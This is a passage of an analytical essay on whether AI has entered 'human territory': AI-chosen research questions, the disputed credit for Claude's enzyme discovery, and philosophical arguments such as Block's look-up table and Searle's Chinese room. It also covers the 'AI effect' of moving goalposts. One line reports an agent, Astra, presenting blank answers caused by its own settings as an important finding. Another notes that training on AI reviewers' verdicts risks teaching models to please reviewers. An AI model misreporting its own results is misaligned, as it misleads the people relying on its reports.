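Few studies let an agent choose its own research question. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that took five projects from choosing the question to finishing the paper, without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but not good enough for a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. No one checked these ratings against human decisions, so the papers may be better or worse than rated.

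People had also chosen the agent's general area in one or two sentences of its instructions, and changing those sentences in trial runs changed the kind of research it produced. A human researcher's choice of question also depends on context like this. For example, a doctoral student who joins a virus laboratory will probably ask a question about viruses.

### Who chose the enzyme?

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how about 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database. They started with over 200,000 reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA), narrowed these down to 3,500 candidate systems, and wrote reports on the 20 that looked most interesting.

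One of these systems combines a known reverse transcriptase with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Laboratory tests showed that the repeats are active when the virus infects a bacterium, but nobody knows what the system does.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that Claude had "only high-level direction from our scientists". By the company's account, people wrote the initial prompt and did the later laboratory work, while the agents used their own judgement to choose which candidates to pursue.

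Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, gives a different account. Mestre had used Claude extensively and kept unpublished drafts and analyses of these systems on a private account. "It is essentially the same finding," Mestre told CNN. Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work, but thinks it more likely that human direction and earlier scientific knowledge played a much larger part than the company's description implies. Recul reports that Anthropic didn't respond to CNN's request for comment.

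The two accounts differ on where the idea came from, but even if everything Anthropic says is true, it isn't clear who chose the question. People decided to look for unknown molecular machines in DNA, and they supplied the database. If they also told the agents to look at reverse transcriptases, they had made most of the important choices. If they asked only for something unusual, the agents made many more of them. Repeats had already led biologists to CRISPR, so a row of repeats was an obvious lead for the agents, as it would have been for a human biologist.

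Outside scientists are also divided. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN that such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts", and pointed out that four of the team's six members are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London sees a real change, because an agent was given a broad direction and judged for itself what mattered in the data.

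Mestre's claim could even be evidence of the agents' good judgement. If Mestre's work never reached them, they picked out of 200,000 enzymes a system that a specialist had independently thought worth studying for a doctorate. But if it did reach them somehow, their choice is no evidence of judgement. Publishing the prompt and the agents' full records would help outsiders decide between these explanations.

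### A difference in kind, or too little feedback?

Models might be bad at choosing questions because they altogether lack something the task requires, such as caring about the answer. Or they might just have had too little practice. Hughes and colleagues point out that people seldom fully record how ideas develop. A published paper presents the question that worked out, while the abandoned ones stay in notebooks, so a model trained on papers gets very few examples of bad choices. Reinforcement learning is also hard to use, because it can take years to find out whether a research question was a good one.

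The study of alignment failures supports the feedback explanation. When agents could find out within about an hour whether an idea had worked, they chose directions as well as experienced researchers did. Epoch's test is the best evidence against that explanation. Its models had a score to aim for and 3,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 75 hours of training for each alignment failure, and they still didn't invent anything comparable to SDPO. But each trial may have used much more compute, and they had to improve on a strong method instead of an untreated model.

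People don't get much feedback on their choice of research questions either. A scientist might finish a few dozen projects in a career, though supervisors and colleagues teach some of what experience doesn't. So a shortage of feedback can explain the gap between models and people only if models also need more feedback than people do. Such a difference in learning efficiency could shrink gradually, as it seems to have done for unfamiliar games.

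AI reviewers might supply some of the missing feedback, since they found real faults in the two rejected papers. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewers recognise quality or just reject everything. Testing them on a mix of bad papers and strong unpublished ones would answer that. If the reviewers can pick out the strong papers, developers could use their verdicts as a training score, though this risks teaching models to please reviewers.

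I think the evidence so far slightly favours scarce feedback over a difference in kind, mainly because agents choose well when they can test their choices quickly. A better test would give a model plenty of feedback on questions and see whether its judgement carries over to a new field. Developers could train a model on 20,000 old research proposals in chemistry and biology and their outcomes, then ask it to choose between old proposals in geology. The model's training text would have to end before anyone knew the geology results. If it went from guessing to matching experienced geologists, its earlier weakness was probably due to a lack of feedback. If it improved in chemistry and biology but was still guessing in geology, however many proposals it had trained on, a difference in kind would look more likely.

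Choosing between two proposals is easier than thinking of one, so an AI that chose well might still be unable to come up with a good proposal itself. A funding body could test whether it can by funding a mix of projects proposed by people and by AI, without telling the reviewers or the scientists doing the work which were which. The results would take several years.

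## Whether performance shows understanding

All the tests described so far judge AI by its results. Some critics think results can't settle whether AI has entered human territory, because what matters to them is how a machine arrives at its answers. A student who memorises the answers to a physics exam can get full marks without understanding any physics. If AI's successes are like that, even perfect scores would not show that it had crossed the barrier.

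### Inferring intelligence from behaviour

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*. They adopt a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and conclude that language models already have it.

Chen and colleagues argue by inference to the best explanation, as a doctor does when reasoning from symptoms to a diagnosis. Vannacci sets out their argument in *Intelligenza umana e LLM* before criticising it. Language models solve new mathematical problems, pass professional exams in different fields, write working code and carry skills from one field to another. When a person does these things, we conclude that the person is intelligent without looking inside their head. Chen and colleagues say we should apply the same standard to machines.

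Erika Johnson, writing for the authors' university, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and ordinary conversation, as in the Turing test. The expert tier includes gold-medal olympiad results, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The authors thought leading models had reached both. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which the authors don't demand because very few people make any. In November, Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. His expertise steered the work, but the proof still makes the authors' case stronger than it was in February.

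Chen and colleagues also answer several objections, including that language models have no world model, or internal representation of how things work. They reply that having one requires only "the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed". By this standard, a system has a world model if it can work out how closing a street would affect a café's lunch trade. Researchers can test for a world model defined this way, but the definition won't satisfy anyone who thinks a system could make such predictions without understanding them.

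Another objection is that general intelligence needs a body. The authors reply that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. They think the demand for a body reflects a bias towards humans. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story finds this inconsistent with their definition, which itself measures intelligence by what humans can do. Humans can control their bodies, so if motor control counts as one of those abilities, an alien that can only talk may be intelligent but would not fully meet the definition.

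The authors could answer that "almost all" allows for some gaps, or that moving a hand isn't a cognitive task. But a cook who adjusts to an oven that runs hot is thinking as well as moving, so the authors would still need a rule for what counts as cognitive. Feser (2026) adds in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* that the definition is circular if "cognitive" just means "requiring intelligence". *Turing cycles*, a blog post on the article, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so AI may have it in one sense and lack it in another. The authors could avoid these problems by listing the tasks they mean, though "AI can do these tasks" is a more modest conclusion than "AI has general intelligence".

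On agency, they concede that language models don't form goals of their own and usually act only when someone gives them a task. They compare such a model to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as answering accurately but only when asked. They argue that such an oracle would be intelligent, so intelligence doesn't require autonomy. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, objects that *general* intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals when a situation calls for them.

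Even if the paper is right about the word "intelligence", the oracle is a poor example of something that has entered open-ended territory. It could tell the café owner how to shorten the lunch queue, but it would never point out the queue unless asked.

The authors treat slow learning in a similar way. Language models need far more text than a child does, but the authors reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took one year. The two are equally skilled at chess, but by Chollet's measure the faster learner is more intelligent, so this reply works only for people who define intelligence by what a system can already do.

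### The look-up table

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, argues that right answers are not enough for intelligence. He relies on a machine that Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Suppose a huge team of programmers writes down every sensible typed conversation that could fit into an hour and stores them all in the machine. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. After the interrogator's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. It would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

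Nobody could build this machine. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the number of possible sequences of just 100 words is

$$50{,}000^{100} = 5^{100} \times 10^{400} \approx 10^{470}$$

A machine that conversed by looking up memorised sequences of words would need far too much storage, even if it left out the gibberish that makes up most possible sequences. Block supposed, for the sake of argument, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words. Five of them make 100 words, which gives 10⁷⁵ sequences, while the Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms. An hour's conversation of 100 sentences gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ sequences, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, whose calculation appears in *…“blockhead” argument…* (2015), concluded from the laws of physics that a memorising machine could pass a Turing test of no more than a few seconds.

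A large language model has something like 10¹² adjustable settings, too few to store a reply for every possible conversation, so it must work out most of its replies from something much more compact than a table of them. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson describes an argument that several philosophers and computer scientists have built on this point. They say we can explain how a compact program could converse so well only by supposing that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds the argument interesting but doesn't commit to it.

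Maudlin accepts that the table is impossibly large but thinks this doesn't matter, because a counterexample to a definition only has to be conceivable. The table would give the right answers without being intelligent, so intelligence must be more than the ability to give them.

This argument works against a definition, but Chen and colleagues also offer an inference from evidence. A doctor who diagnoses measles from a rash doesn't claim that nothing else could conceivably cause the rash. Since nobody can build the table, it can't explain anything a real machine does. Maudlin argues that language models prove an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. But that assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

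His better argument against the inference itself is that we should take into account everything we know. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but one who knows that the shop also sells convincing imitations should look more closely. We know that engineers built language models, and that the models never grew up or went to school, so a good answer is weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a person.

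That is a good reason to look more closely, which can often settle the matter. Block imagines a man called Jones playing brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who made Jones play a single opponent would soon find him out. Researchers can likewise give a model problems that nobody has solved, or examine the network itself. In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, one contributor cites research on induction heads, which are parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. They work even on random strings of words, so they are not stored answers. Induction heads are a long way from understanding, but finding them shows that researchers can discover some of how a model reaches its answers.

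Block's view is also less hostile to AI than Maudlin's use of it might suggest. He says that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, even if people had built it. His table isn't intelligent because a programmer had already thought of every reply, but no programmer had thought of the proofs that OpenAI's model produced in October.

### Does knowing the mechanism make a difference?

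In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature* in April, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and language models as comparable black boxes that we judge by their output. He argues that human intelligence is a natural phenomenon nobody fully understands, and that we have no other explanation for what people do. Engineers, however, designed language models and know that they work by statistically predicting the next token. He considers this enough to explain the models' behaviour without adding intelligence. To establish that a machine had general intelligence, he would want evidence that its known mechanism could not fully explain what it does.

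No computer program could meet this demand, because everything a program does follows from its mechanism. If neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour in terms of neurons, Vannacci's reasoning would also seem to remove our grounds for calling one another intelligent. Next-token prediction also explains little, since it describes what developers trained the network to do but not how the network finds, say, the key step of a proof. Leon Bergen, one of the four authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

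Another reply in *Nature*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, pays more attention to behaviour. A longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that different processes can lead to the same output. It cites a comparison of how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdicts by different criteria, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models stayed confident. It also mentions pigeons that learned to pick out photographs of people, including ones they had never seen, which nobody takes as evidence that pigeons are good at abstract reasoning.

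In both cases, though, further behaviour reveals the difference. A test can measure the models' overconfidence, and a pigeon that sorts photographs of people can't answer questions about them. These examples are good reasons to use broader tests, but not to stop judging machines by what they do.

### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that no behaviour could be enough to show understanding comes from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagines a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in notes in Chinese, and the person uses the rulebook to match the characters by shape and pass other characters back. The rules work so well that the people outside believe they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but the person inside doesn't understand any of the notes. Searle argued that a computer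 does just what this person does, so running a program can't be enough for understanding, because a program responds to the form of symbols (syntax), while understanding requires their meaning (semantics).

The size of Block's table doesn't answer Searle's argument, because his rulebook could contain any program. The usual reply is that the person is only one part of a system. A brain can understand Chinese even though no single neuron does, so perhaps the person, the rulebook and the notes understand it together. Searle answered that if the person memorised the rulebook and left the room, they would be the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

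Defenders of the reply say that this person's head would then contain two systems, because the person could produce the right answer to a question in Chinese about the last note but couldn't say in English what the note was about. Searle's supporters think it obvious that nothing there understands Chinese, but that intuition may be unreliable because the example makes the process seem simple. If the rulebook were a language model with 10¹² settings, each used in one multiplication per word, a person doing one multiplication a second would need more than 30,000 years to produce a single word.

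Feser uses Searle's distinction between syntax and semantics and compares AI to stage magic. Illusionists such as Penn and Teller use ordinary methods, so however good their tricks become, we know they aren't doing real magic. He thinks we likewise know that AI only simulates intelligence. But we know that sleight of hand can't produce magic because magic would have to break the laws of nature, and nobody has shown that understanding would. Neurons, like computers, respond only to physical signals, yet most people think that brains made of them understand things. Feser can reject the comparison with neurons because he believes the human intellect is partly immaterial, but many critics of AI would not accept that.

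For some tasks, there is also no difference between simulating and doing. A machine that simulates a mathematician well enough to write a valid new proof has proved the theorem, whereas a simulated storm produces no rain.

### Patterns of words

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more testable objection in 2020. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and starts to reply in place of one of the islanders. It can keep up small talk. But when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never encountered a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. Bender and other co-authors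 later called language models "stochastic parrots" that stitch together pieces of text without reference to meaning.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, separates two claims that Bender and Koller make. One is that a model can't learn enough about the world from text to respond well. The other is that text without any connection to the world can't, even in principle, teach a model meaning. The bear example tests the first claim, and current models can give sensible advice about bears. Unlike the octopus, they have read a great deal about bears, but so have most people who have never encountered one.

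Guerzhoy interprets the parrot comparison as likening language models to n-gram models, which choose the next word by counting what has followed the last few words in other texts. An n-gram model has a fixed window, so it can't add two numbers too long to fit in it. If language models worked this way, they could not write long, original proofs.

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, now puts more weight on a different criticism, that benchmark scores don't support the claim that a system can reason unless we have a theory of how it produces its answers. She argues that people may see a system model which words follow which and interpret this as reasoning. But we can know that a system does something reliably without knowing how. Doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain for decades before anyone discovered its mechanism. Scores without a theory are still a poor guide to when a system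 will fail, as the Go players who beat KataGo showed.

### Reckoning and judgment

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes reckoning, or skilled calculation with representations, from judgment, in which the thinker is committed to the world itself and takes responsibility for getting it right. He thought AI could become extremely good at reckoning, but that none of the methods of the time were leading to judgment.

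Suppose the café's booking system lists table four as free, but the ceiling above it is leaking. A system that only reckons will seat someone there because it relies on the record alone. A waiter with judgment knows that the record is supposed to describe the room, checks the room, and cares whether a customer gets wet.

Understanding shows partly in behaviour, and the behavioural evidence is mixed. In Epoch AI's pilot experiment, Astra reported blank answers as an important finding when its own settings had caused them, which looks like reckoning without judgment. But in the maze game, Astra wrote a tool to test its picture of the game by comparing its predictions with what happened. In the discussion on Leiter Reports, the legal philosopher Brian Leiter says that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks this is because models learn from written opinions,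 which leave out the unwritten reasons that often decide a case. If he is right, the problem would be missing information, and better access to those reasons might help.

Caring is different, because a machine might always check the ceiling without caring about anyone, just as a bored waiter might check it only to avoid trouble. Smith could reply that people who don't care eventually miss something that nobody told them to check. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about long-term reliability, which employers can test without knowing what the machine feels.

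### Which objections make predictions

Searle's argument implies nothing about how a machine will behave, since he grants from the start that the room's answers are perfect. He was consistent about this, and Aaronson notes that if Searle's best friend turned out to have a microchip for a brain, Searle would have concluded that the friend had never been a person. Feser names no task that AI will never do. He attributes programs' occasional mistakes to a lack of understanding, but says that more data might fix them and give only a better simulation, so success would not count against his view. Vannacci predicts no failures either, and the look-up table argument implies none, although an engineer could open up a particular machine to find out whether it was just a look-up table.

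Marcus and his co-authors predict that language models will be unreliable in unfamiliar situations, struggle with long tasks, and depend on people to set and check their work. Epoch's office tests still support much of this. They also wrote when AI had solved only isolated mathematical problems, and they attributed those successes to recombining known techniques. AI's mathematical results in 2026 count against that part of their case. Predictions also follow from Bender and Koller's claim about what text can teach, and from the part of Smith's account about checking records against the world. According to Guerzhoy, a surprising number of sceptical arguments are claims that a model can't learn some ability from a feasible amount of data. A model that learned the ability would refute such a claim.

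Aaronson noticed that critics often mix the two kinds of argument. They say that a machine could never really think, then support this with a list of things it will never do, such as compose symphonies. He suggests asking what they would conclude if a machine did everything on the list. If they would still deny that it thinks, their objection doesn't depend on what machines can do.

The claim that AI has crossed a barrier is meaningful when it names a kind of task and a standard of success, and a person can accept such a claim while agreeing with Searle. If "human territory" instead means tasks done with understanding in Searle's sense, no benchmark or proof could show whether AI has entered it. Searle might still be right, because a claim can be true even if no behaviour would reveal it. His argument gives a café owner no reason to expect an AI manager to fail, so the manager's success would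 not count against it.

Whether AI systems are conscious, and whether their interests matter morally, are further questions that evidence about their capabilities does not settle.

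## Why the line keeps moving

Machines have done quite a few of the things people said they would never do, and those who named one ability have often responded by naming another. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) describes this as the AI effect, in which people assume a task takes intelligence until a machine succeeds at it, then decide it doesn't. Turing similarly expected people to be slow to see intelligence in any machine whose behaviour they could explain and predict, which suggests that experts will often be the least impressed.

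AI enthusiasts call this moving the goalposts. The accusation is sometimes fair, but people can also have good reasons to give up a test, so it helps to look at what they said and when.

### Where people drew the line

Arithmetic was an early case. In 1938 the psychologist Louis Thurstone included numerical calculation in his tests of primary mental abilities. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) cites the view that calculating machines later helped make arithmetic a smaller part of intelligence tests.

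The best-known forecast about chess comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Davis recalls in *Retrospective Review of Gödel, Escher, Bach* that Hofstadter thought some programs might beat anyone at chess, but "they will be programs of general intelligence" rather than just chess programs. He thought such a program might even turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

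Davis notes that Deep Blue couldn't answer elementary questions about chess, such as what checkmate is. In February 1996 it won a game against Kasparov but lost the match, and The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* reported Hofstadter's reaction: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He compared playing chess without deep thinking to flying without flapping your wings. In 1979 he had ranked chess with music and literature as a creative activity, but he now thought that music and literature required a soul and chess did not.

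In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, Douglas Hofstadter asked, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He complained that its victory revealed nothing about how people play. By 2023 he had changed his mind about modern AI and said it terrified him.

Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, asked in the 1996 report what "the new arbitrary measure" would be. He suggested Go, or a computer that could fill in a tax form without getting its owner audited. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 20 years later, at least a decade before most pundits had thought it possible, according to ChessBase's *Machine creativity*.

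Turing proposed conversation as a test in 1950 and predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". A machine passed a version of his test in 2025, but many people still dispute that machines think. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* says that the result barely made the news. It says the same of GPT-4's score in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, the test that American lawyers take to qualify.

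Exam-setters have since written much harder questions. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes the creators of one such test, Humanity's Last Exam, as claiming that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on "closed-ended, verifiable questions". OpenAI had already chosen economically valuable work as its test in its 2018 charter, and Chollet had chosen unfamiliar puzzles in 2019.

Turing proposed conversation as a test long before machines mastered chess, which doesn't fit the usual story of a steady retreat from chess to Go, then to conversation, exams, puzzles and finally jobs. Jobs fit that story even less well, because Simon predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" (quoted in Communications of the ACM). So a sceptic who says in 2026 that AI must do real jobs may be repeating a goal that AI's founders set for themselves.

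### McCarthy's two complaints

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", reportedly complained, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, finds books that attribute the remark to him and gives symbolic mathematics as an example. Early AI researchers wanted programs that could do tasks such as factoring polynomials, and they made such good progress that people came to treat the subject as part of the study of algorithms instead of AI.

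Some people refused to call Deep Blue intelligent, and McCarthy was also one of its critics. McCarthy (1989) had already complained that chess programming was becoming a sport and a business instead of a science. Weeks after Kasparov lost the 1997 match, McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, recalled a Russian mathematician's remark that chess was the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. He thought computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had concentrated on breeding flies for races, which would have produced "very fast fruit flies" but only a little science.

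One of the methods McCarthy had in mind was considering only a few promising moves, as human players do. Early programs also discarded moves that looked poor, but they sometimes discarded good ones, so from about 1969 programmers relied on computing power to examine every move. People also divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and think about each part before considering how the parts interact. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 32 squares wide. He expected people to play almost as well on it as on the normal board, while programs like those of 1997 would have too many moves to consider and couldn't look far ahead.

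McCarthy's two complaints are consistent. He objected when people dismissed a method just because it worked, and he also thought a program could win at chess without the abilities that had made chess worth studying.

### Do people protect what makes them special?

One explanation of the AI effect is that people want to remain different from machines. Walbert (2026) quotes the writer L. M. Sacasas, who calls this the "human of the gaps", after the old argument that God explains whatever science cannot. If people define themselves by what machines can't yet do, each advance leaves them with less. That definition has the flaw Simon saw in "ill-structured problem", because it describes only what is left over.

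Psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford University, tested this explanation after noticing that people who discussed AlphaGo's victories often sounded defensive and turned to what AI still couldn't do. Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?*, describes how they listed 20 human attributes. AI shares ten of these, such as using language, using logic and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having beliefs, being moral and having relationships. They then asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. People rated humans higher on all 20, even on doing computations, but the gap was much smaller for the shared attributes.

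In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable qualities of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctive attributes, including personality, morality and relationships.

Santoro and Monin ran five studies with 5,111 participants. They checked whether the effect came from participants treating any non-human thing as if it were human, or guessing what the researchers wanted, and neither seemed to explain it. In the last study, a brief mention of advances in AI was enough to produce the effect. Santoro and Monin's summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, doesn't give the size of the effect, and neither does Simmons.

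Santoro and Monin also expected people who read about AI to rate logic, language and the other attributes humans share with machines as less essential to being human, but the ratings didn't drop. The researchers called their result "the AI Effect", a name already used for the idea that an ability loses status when a machine acquires it. Their participants instead gave more weight to other attributes.

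The studies also don't show that experts behave this way. The participants were members of the public, and they rated what is essential to being human, not whether a benchmark measures intelligence. To test experts, researchers could describe a new benchmark to several hundred of them and tell a random half that a machine had passed it, without saying how. If that half thought worse of the benchmark than the other half did, that would be the AI effect. Researchers could also tell another group that the machine passed by trying every possible answer, to see how much experts' opinions depend on having a good reason to think less of the benchmark.

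Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and later results are mixed. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, ran three experiments with 920 people in China. In the first, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT had become remarkably good at things like planning, communication and thought. A second group read that robots were still primitive, with a robot vacuum cleaner as an example, and a third read nothing. All three groups then rated these abilities on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans).

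| What people read | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Robots are highly capable | 4.65 |
| Nothing | 5.01 |
| Robots are still primitive | 5.20 |

The gap between the top two rows is about 0.46 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call small to medium. In the second experiment, people again rated planning and thought lower after reading about capable robots (4.85 versus 5.27), while their ratings of feelings and desires hardly changed.

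Here people did downgrade the abilities machines had acquired. Xu and colleagues suggest that Santoro and Monin found no such drop because their list included things machines have long done, such as computation, which people may never have rated highly. But the scale could also explain the drop, because participants used it to compare humans with robots. Someone who had just learned that robots plan well might give planning a lower number without feeling defensive. In the second experiment, the feeling that robots were blurring the boundary with humans accounted for only about a fifth of the effect.

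Other studies support parts of the explanation. In *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020) found that comparisons with machines led people to value attributes such as emotional responsiveness more. Esade's *The invisible shift* describes research in which science and engineering students who read about AI taking jobs were more likely to stress creativity on their résumés, though that may just be a sensible way to look for work.

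However, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) found in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* that after seeing answers from a language model, people gave higher ratings to their own abilities to act and feel, but considered those abilities less uniquely human. If people wanted to protect human uniqueness, we would expect them to consider those abilities more uniquely human.

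### Better reasons to give up a test

People may also give up a test because they have learned something. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) suggests that revised tests may reflect a better understanding of intelligence, even if they look like attempts to exclude machines. In 1950 nobody knew how much of chess a machine could do by search alone, so Deep Blue's success taught people about chess as well as about computers.

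A machine can also reveal a condition that people relied on but never stated. In *Summits and Goalposts*, gus1365199 describes a student who knew several friends only through online text. A discussion of AI companions made the student realise that these friendships included an unspoken assumption that if one friend travelled near the other's home, they would meet. The student didn't invent this condition to exclude AI, since it would already have hurt if a friend had visited without getting in touch.

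Success at a task can also stop being good evidence of a broader ability once developers start building systems for that task. A person learns chess with the same brain that learns everything else, so superb play is some evidence of other abilities, but Deep Blue's chips could only play chess. Suppose ten systems pass a test because they have the general ability it is meant to measure, and one passes through a trick. A system that passes then has a 91% chance of having the ability. If developers build 40 more systems solely to pass the same test, and all of them pass without the ability, the chance falls to 10 in 51, or about 20%.

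In the Scientific American essay, a friend of the author argues that people in 1995 would have considered today's AI humanlike, perhaps superhuman. They probably would have, but partly because everyone they knew who could explain physics fluently and draft a will could also be trusted to notice that a report was full of blank answers. Epoch AI's office tests show that the same can't be assumed of current models.

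### How to tell an honest revision

gus1365199 borrows a distinction from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune there. Astronomers who believed that everything circled the Earth had kept adding small extra circles to their model to fit each new observation, without predicting anything new. A critic of AI who revises a test can likewise make a new prediction or merely explain away the machine's success.

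Anyone can check this from dated statements by asking three questions:

1. Did the person state the new line before a machine passed the old one?
2. Is there a reason for the new line that doesn't depend on the machine's success?
3. Could a machine pass the new line, and could other people tell if it had?

Suppose a café owner says in January that no AI could manage the café because it couldn't draw up a staff rota. By June an agent does the rota well, and the owner says a real manager must also calm angry customers. If the owner's last job advertisement for a manager already asked for that, the requirements haven't changed. If the owner says instead that a real manager needs a warmth nobody can observe, no agent could ever qualify.

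On chess, McCarthy does well by all three questions. Eight years before Kasparov's defeat, he complained that the programs used brute force instead of methods that harder problems require. That would have been just as true if Deep Blue had lost. He also proposed a test that a machine could pass, a tournament with one second per move on identical, modest computers.

Hofstadter's record is more mixed. Music and literature were already on his list in 1979, so he didn't add them after computers succeeded at chess. He also made a forecast clear enough to be proved wrong, and admitted that it had been. But he ranked chess with the arts in 1979 and below them in 1996. Chess had no less emotional depth by then, so the machine's success seems to have prompted the change. Listeners can judge whether a computer has written good music, but if music requires a soul, no piece of music could show that the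 computer had one.

People who dismiss the 2025 Turing test results because of Block's look-up table argument are not moving the line, since he published it in 1981. Someone who accepted the test until a machine passed it needs a different justification. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) proposes a new line, whether a system can coherently explain and defend the creative process behind a proof or an artwork. Readers can check this, and Claude's failure to give a readable account of its Riemann proof suggests that AI had not crossed that line as of November. The paper also raises the question of whether people would have to move the line again if machines passed. One difficulty with this test is that many human artists and mathematicians can't explain where their ideas came from either.

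The ARC series does well on reasons, because Chollet published his definition of intelligence in 2019, and on passability, because machines have passed. ARC Prize also stated in advance what it expected of ARC-AGI-3 and accepted that the result contradicted it. The series does less well on timing, because ARC-AGI-2 came out about three months after o3 had reached roughly 80% on the first version. gus1365199 counts the series as honest revision, but also expected, months before Astra's results, that the next apparent endpoint would probably turn out not to be the last. If every version is only a step towards the next, passing one can show that machines have gained a particular ability, but not that they have reached general intelligence.

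*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared within weeks of o3's result, argues that o3 is not AGI and proposes testing AI in many simulated worlds, including one where a robot builds housing for astronauts on Mars. The test's designers could make the worlds harder as AI improves. That may be a good way to rank systems, but it sets no fixed line for them to cross.

### Announcing arrival early

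People can also move the line closer to the machine. In 1958, when computers could do very little, Simon and his colleague Allen Newell announced that the world already had machines "that can think, that can learn and that can create", as *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) recounts. They also made a testable prediction that in the "visible future" such machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind.

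In 1996 Simon still said that Deep Blue was thinking. By thinking he meant, in part, knowing where to look for an answer, and he had expected a program to become champion mainly through such selectivity. He admitted that Deep Blue relied on brute force far more than he had foreseen, but he thought it was still selective enough. McCarthy concluded from the same brute force that chess programs had abandoned what mattered. Simon's criterion was old and had a reason behind it, but he accepted much less selectivity than he had once predicted.

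The phrase "AGI era" is worse, because OpenAI's president called AGI a "spiritual concept" instead of applying the company's 2018 definition. Scientific American reports that OpenAI and Microsoft's revised agreement of October 2025 required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. Six months later, the companies dropped the condition that gave such a declaration its force.

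*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that OpenAI's chief executive has questioned whether the term AGI is useful while the company raises money on the promise of building it. *The Benchmark Trap* suggests that economic and political motives lie behind inflated benchmark claims more generally. A motive doesn't make a claim false, and sceptics have motives too, as Santoro and Monin's work suggests. The claim in *Humanity's Last Exam* is fair by the three questions, because it treats a high score as evidence of ability on closed-ended questions only. Treating the same score as proof of general intelligence would lower the bar.

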